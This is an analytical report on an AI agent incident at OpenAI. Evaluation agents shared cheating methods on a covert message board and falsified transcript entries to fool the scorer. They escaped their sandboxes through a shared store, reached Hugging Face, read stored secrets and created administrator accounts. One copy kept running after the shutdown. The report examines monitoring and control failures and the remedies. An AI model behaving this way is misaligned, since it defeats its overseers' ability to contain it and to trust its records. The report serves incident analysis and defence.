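Some of the 198 may be solvable but very hard. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness, which is more than the share that no model has solved. An agent might still have answered some of those correctly by another route.

Task difficulty seems to have mattered partly because the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. Persistence is useful when a task has a solution, but an agent that doesn't stop when it can't solve its task will keep trying less legitimate methods.

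### Falsified records

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. In these cases, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they acknowledge they could have missed it.

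OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless those transcripts came from different logs. Until someone explains the discrepancy, owners of similar systems should assume that an agent able to escape its sandbox can also alter the record of its actions.

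### Where each step failed

OpenAI's instructions allowed each agent to use only the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this restriction at length. OpenAI also required that agents in separate runs not exchange information. It relied on separate sandboxes to enforce this group-level bound, but the sandboxes all had access to the same store. The agents could build the main board with the ordinary permissions they needed to install packages, so the bound failed before any break-in. An engineer could have found the problem by leaving a harmless marker in the store from one sandbox and looking for it from another.

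The evaluation was designed as if an agent with an impossible task would simply fail it. A trial with a few tasks known to be impossible could have shown what the agents did instead, but only if it included enough agents. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 starts a board when it finds none (an invented rate). A trial with 100 agents would then produce a board about 1% of the time, and a run with 30,000 about 95% of the time. Testers can avoid needing so many agents by starting a board themselves and counting how many agents join.

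Verification had to show that no route led from a sandbox to the internet. On 6 July, after the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the store failed. About 35 hours later, another attempt succeeded. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another through a flaw that nobody had reported. A proof that treated the store as reliable software would also have missed this flaw. The safer method is to assume that agents fully control the store and ask what they could reach from there. That would have shown the need for a second barrier that didn't depend on the store.

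ExploitGym is meant to estimate what an agent can do alone, but these agents shared methods, files and even flags, so their scores also stopped measuring what OpenAI wanted to know. OpenAI might have discovered the contact by repeating part of the run with agents that had no access to a common store and comparing the results.

Each agent made its own decisions, but OpenAI had central power to overrule them because it could stop any run. OpenAI had trained its models to delegate work through an official collaboration tool. In the July test, the agents delegated work on the board. A simple chart of which agents assigned work to which others would have exposed the coordinator.

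Monitoring produced several warnings before the attack. One team saw the board in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and responders saw it again on 27 June. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the board or understand its importance. A shared incident log, with one person responsible for connecting the entries, might have helped. Better alarm thresholds wouldn't have fixed the problem, and a moving baseline could have made it worse by treating the messages as normal, since there had been messages in the store for weeks by July.

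The most damaging intervention decision was probably to let the run continue on 27 June. The rebuild then rolled back the shared store but not the model's weights. On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to other systems. Responders later disabled 311 message areas and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI reported that the model family was shut down by 23 July, but found another copy still running and stopped it on 29 July. A drill before the test could have shown how long a full stop takes and whether it reaches every copy.

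### Security faults, bad training or a learning collective

The case can be read as an ordinary security failure in which the intruders were AI agents. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* emphasises that attackers can combine several weaknesses and that containers, the lightweight isolation used in many sandboxes, don't reliably contain what runs inside them. Plenty of evidence supports this reading. Many agents shared one login, other people had left working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and a common service connected sandboxes that should have been separate. With stronger barriers, the agents probably wouldn't have reached Hugging Face. But weak barriers don't explain why the agents tried to get out, or why so many joined once one had succeeded.

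OODA Loop's *What Happened* puts more weight on training, arguing that models in training built a board, shared ways to hack and cheat there, and "were trained on that basis". OpenAI's own findings largely support this. Cheating earned rewards and became more common during training, and a new board appeared soon after the old one was erased. OpenAI nevertheless describes the incident as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The combination may have been rare, but two of its parts came from OpenAI's own choices about training and computing budgets. Without a comparison to a similar model whose training didn't reward cheating, we don't know how much of the behaviour such training would have prevented.

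A third reading is that this was a learning collective, in which shared experience changed what the group could do. The mailboxes, the mistaken belief about the scorer and the sudden rush to join the attack are good evidence for it. Wijk and colleagues also think the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They didn't test this, and individual agents were already very capable. For example, two of them separately took control of the machine around their sandbox.

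These readings are compatible because they explain different parts of the incident. The security faults explain how the agents got out. Training best explains why they looked for a way out and why a board returned after the rebuild. The shared messages best explain why an attack that began with a few agents came to involve 700. An owner who fixed only the security faults would still have agents that cheat inside the sandbox, and one who only blocked messages would still have capable individual agents looking for a way out.

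### What the investigators were allowed to see

Some of the evidence for these readings is more independent than the rest. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and agreed to answer seven questions about an incident period that OpenAI had defined. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the safeguards, OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies. The independent evidence is therefore mostly about how the group of agents behaved in July, while the evidence about training comes from OpenAI.

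OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also say they knew a report like this could discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

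The investigators' findings depended on how much access they had. The transcripts available on their first two visits covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. On the third visit, they received a much larger set and traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in it. They discovered only then that agents had successfully falsified entries, one of the main findings, which they would have missed in the two-day visit OpenAI originally planned.

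The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes and sometimes described misconduct too charitably. The investigators noticed no lies but couldn't rule them out.

Pressure for more openness began before the investigators arrived. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI promised on 24 July to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked the next day for the details to be released so that others in the industry could study them, and for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI's August report answered many questions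 about the sequence of events. But the terms of the outside investigation left much of the critics' case untested, because OODA Loop's main complaint is about training and OpenAI's decisions before the attack.

### Remedies as of August 2026

OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment and stopped all training and use of the main model. It now requires high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network restrictions. This addresses the mistake of letting one service become the way out. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to regularly search for weaknesses, which is a form of reverification.

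In training, OpenAI plans to penalise unsafe behaviour more consistently and to set levels of misconduct at which it will intervene. It also plans to train agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels. These measures address the causes that a rebuild can't remove. To judge whether they work, OpenAI will need to test the new models with impossible tasks and a planted message board, because good behaviour on solvable tasks would be weak evidence.

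OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to the training and evaluation of its leading models. It says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, after using the incident to improve its searches for this kind of behaviour. The monitor also depends on agents continuing to describe their plans openly. They did so in July, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning.

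The monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is much stricter than the response in June, but it still allows the activity to continue for up to an hour after detection. In July, the board carried an average of about 580 messages and files an hour, and one confirmed success was enough to redirect hundreds of agents. Software therefore has to be able to cut off communication before a person finishes investigating. In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to halt evaluations across the company and to stop them automatically if nobody answered an alert.
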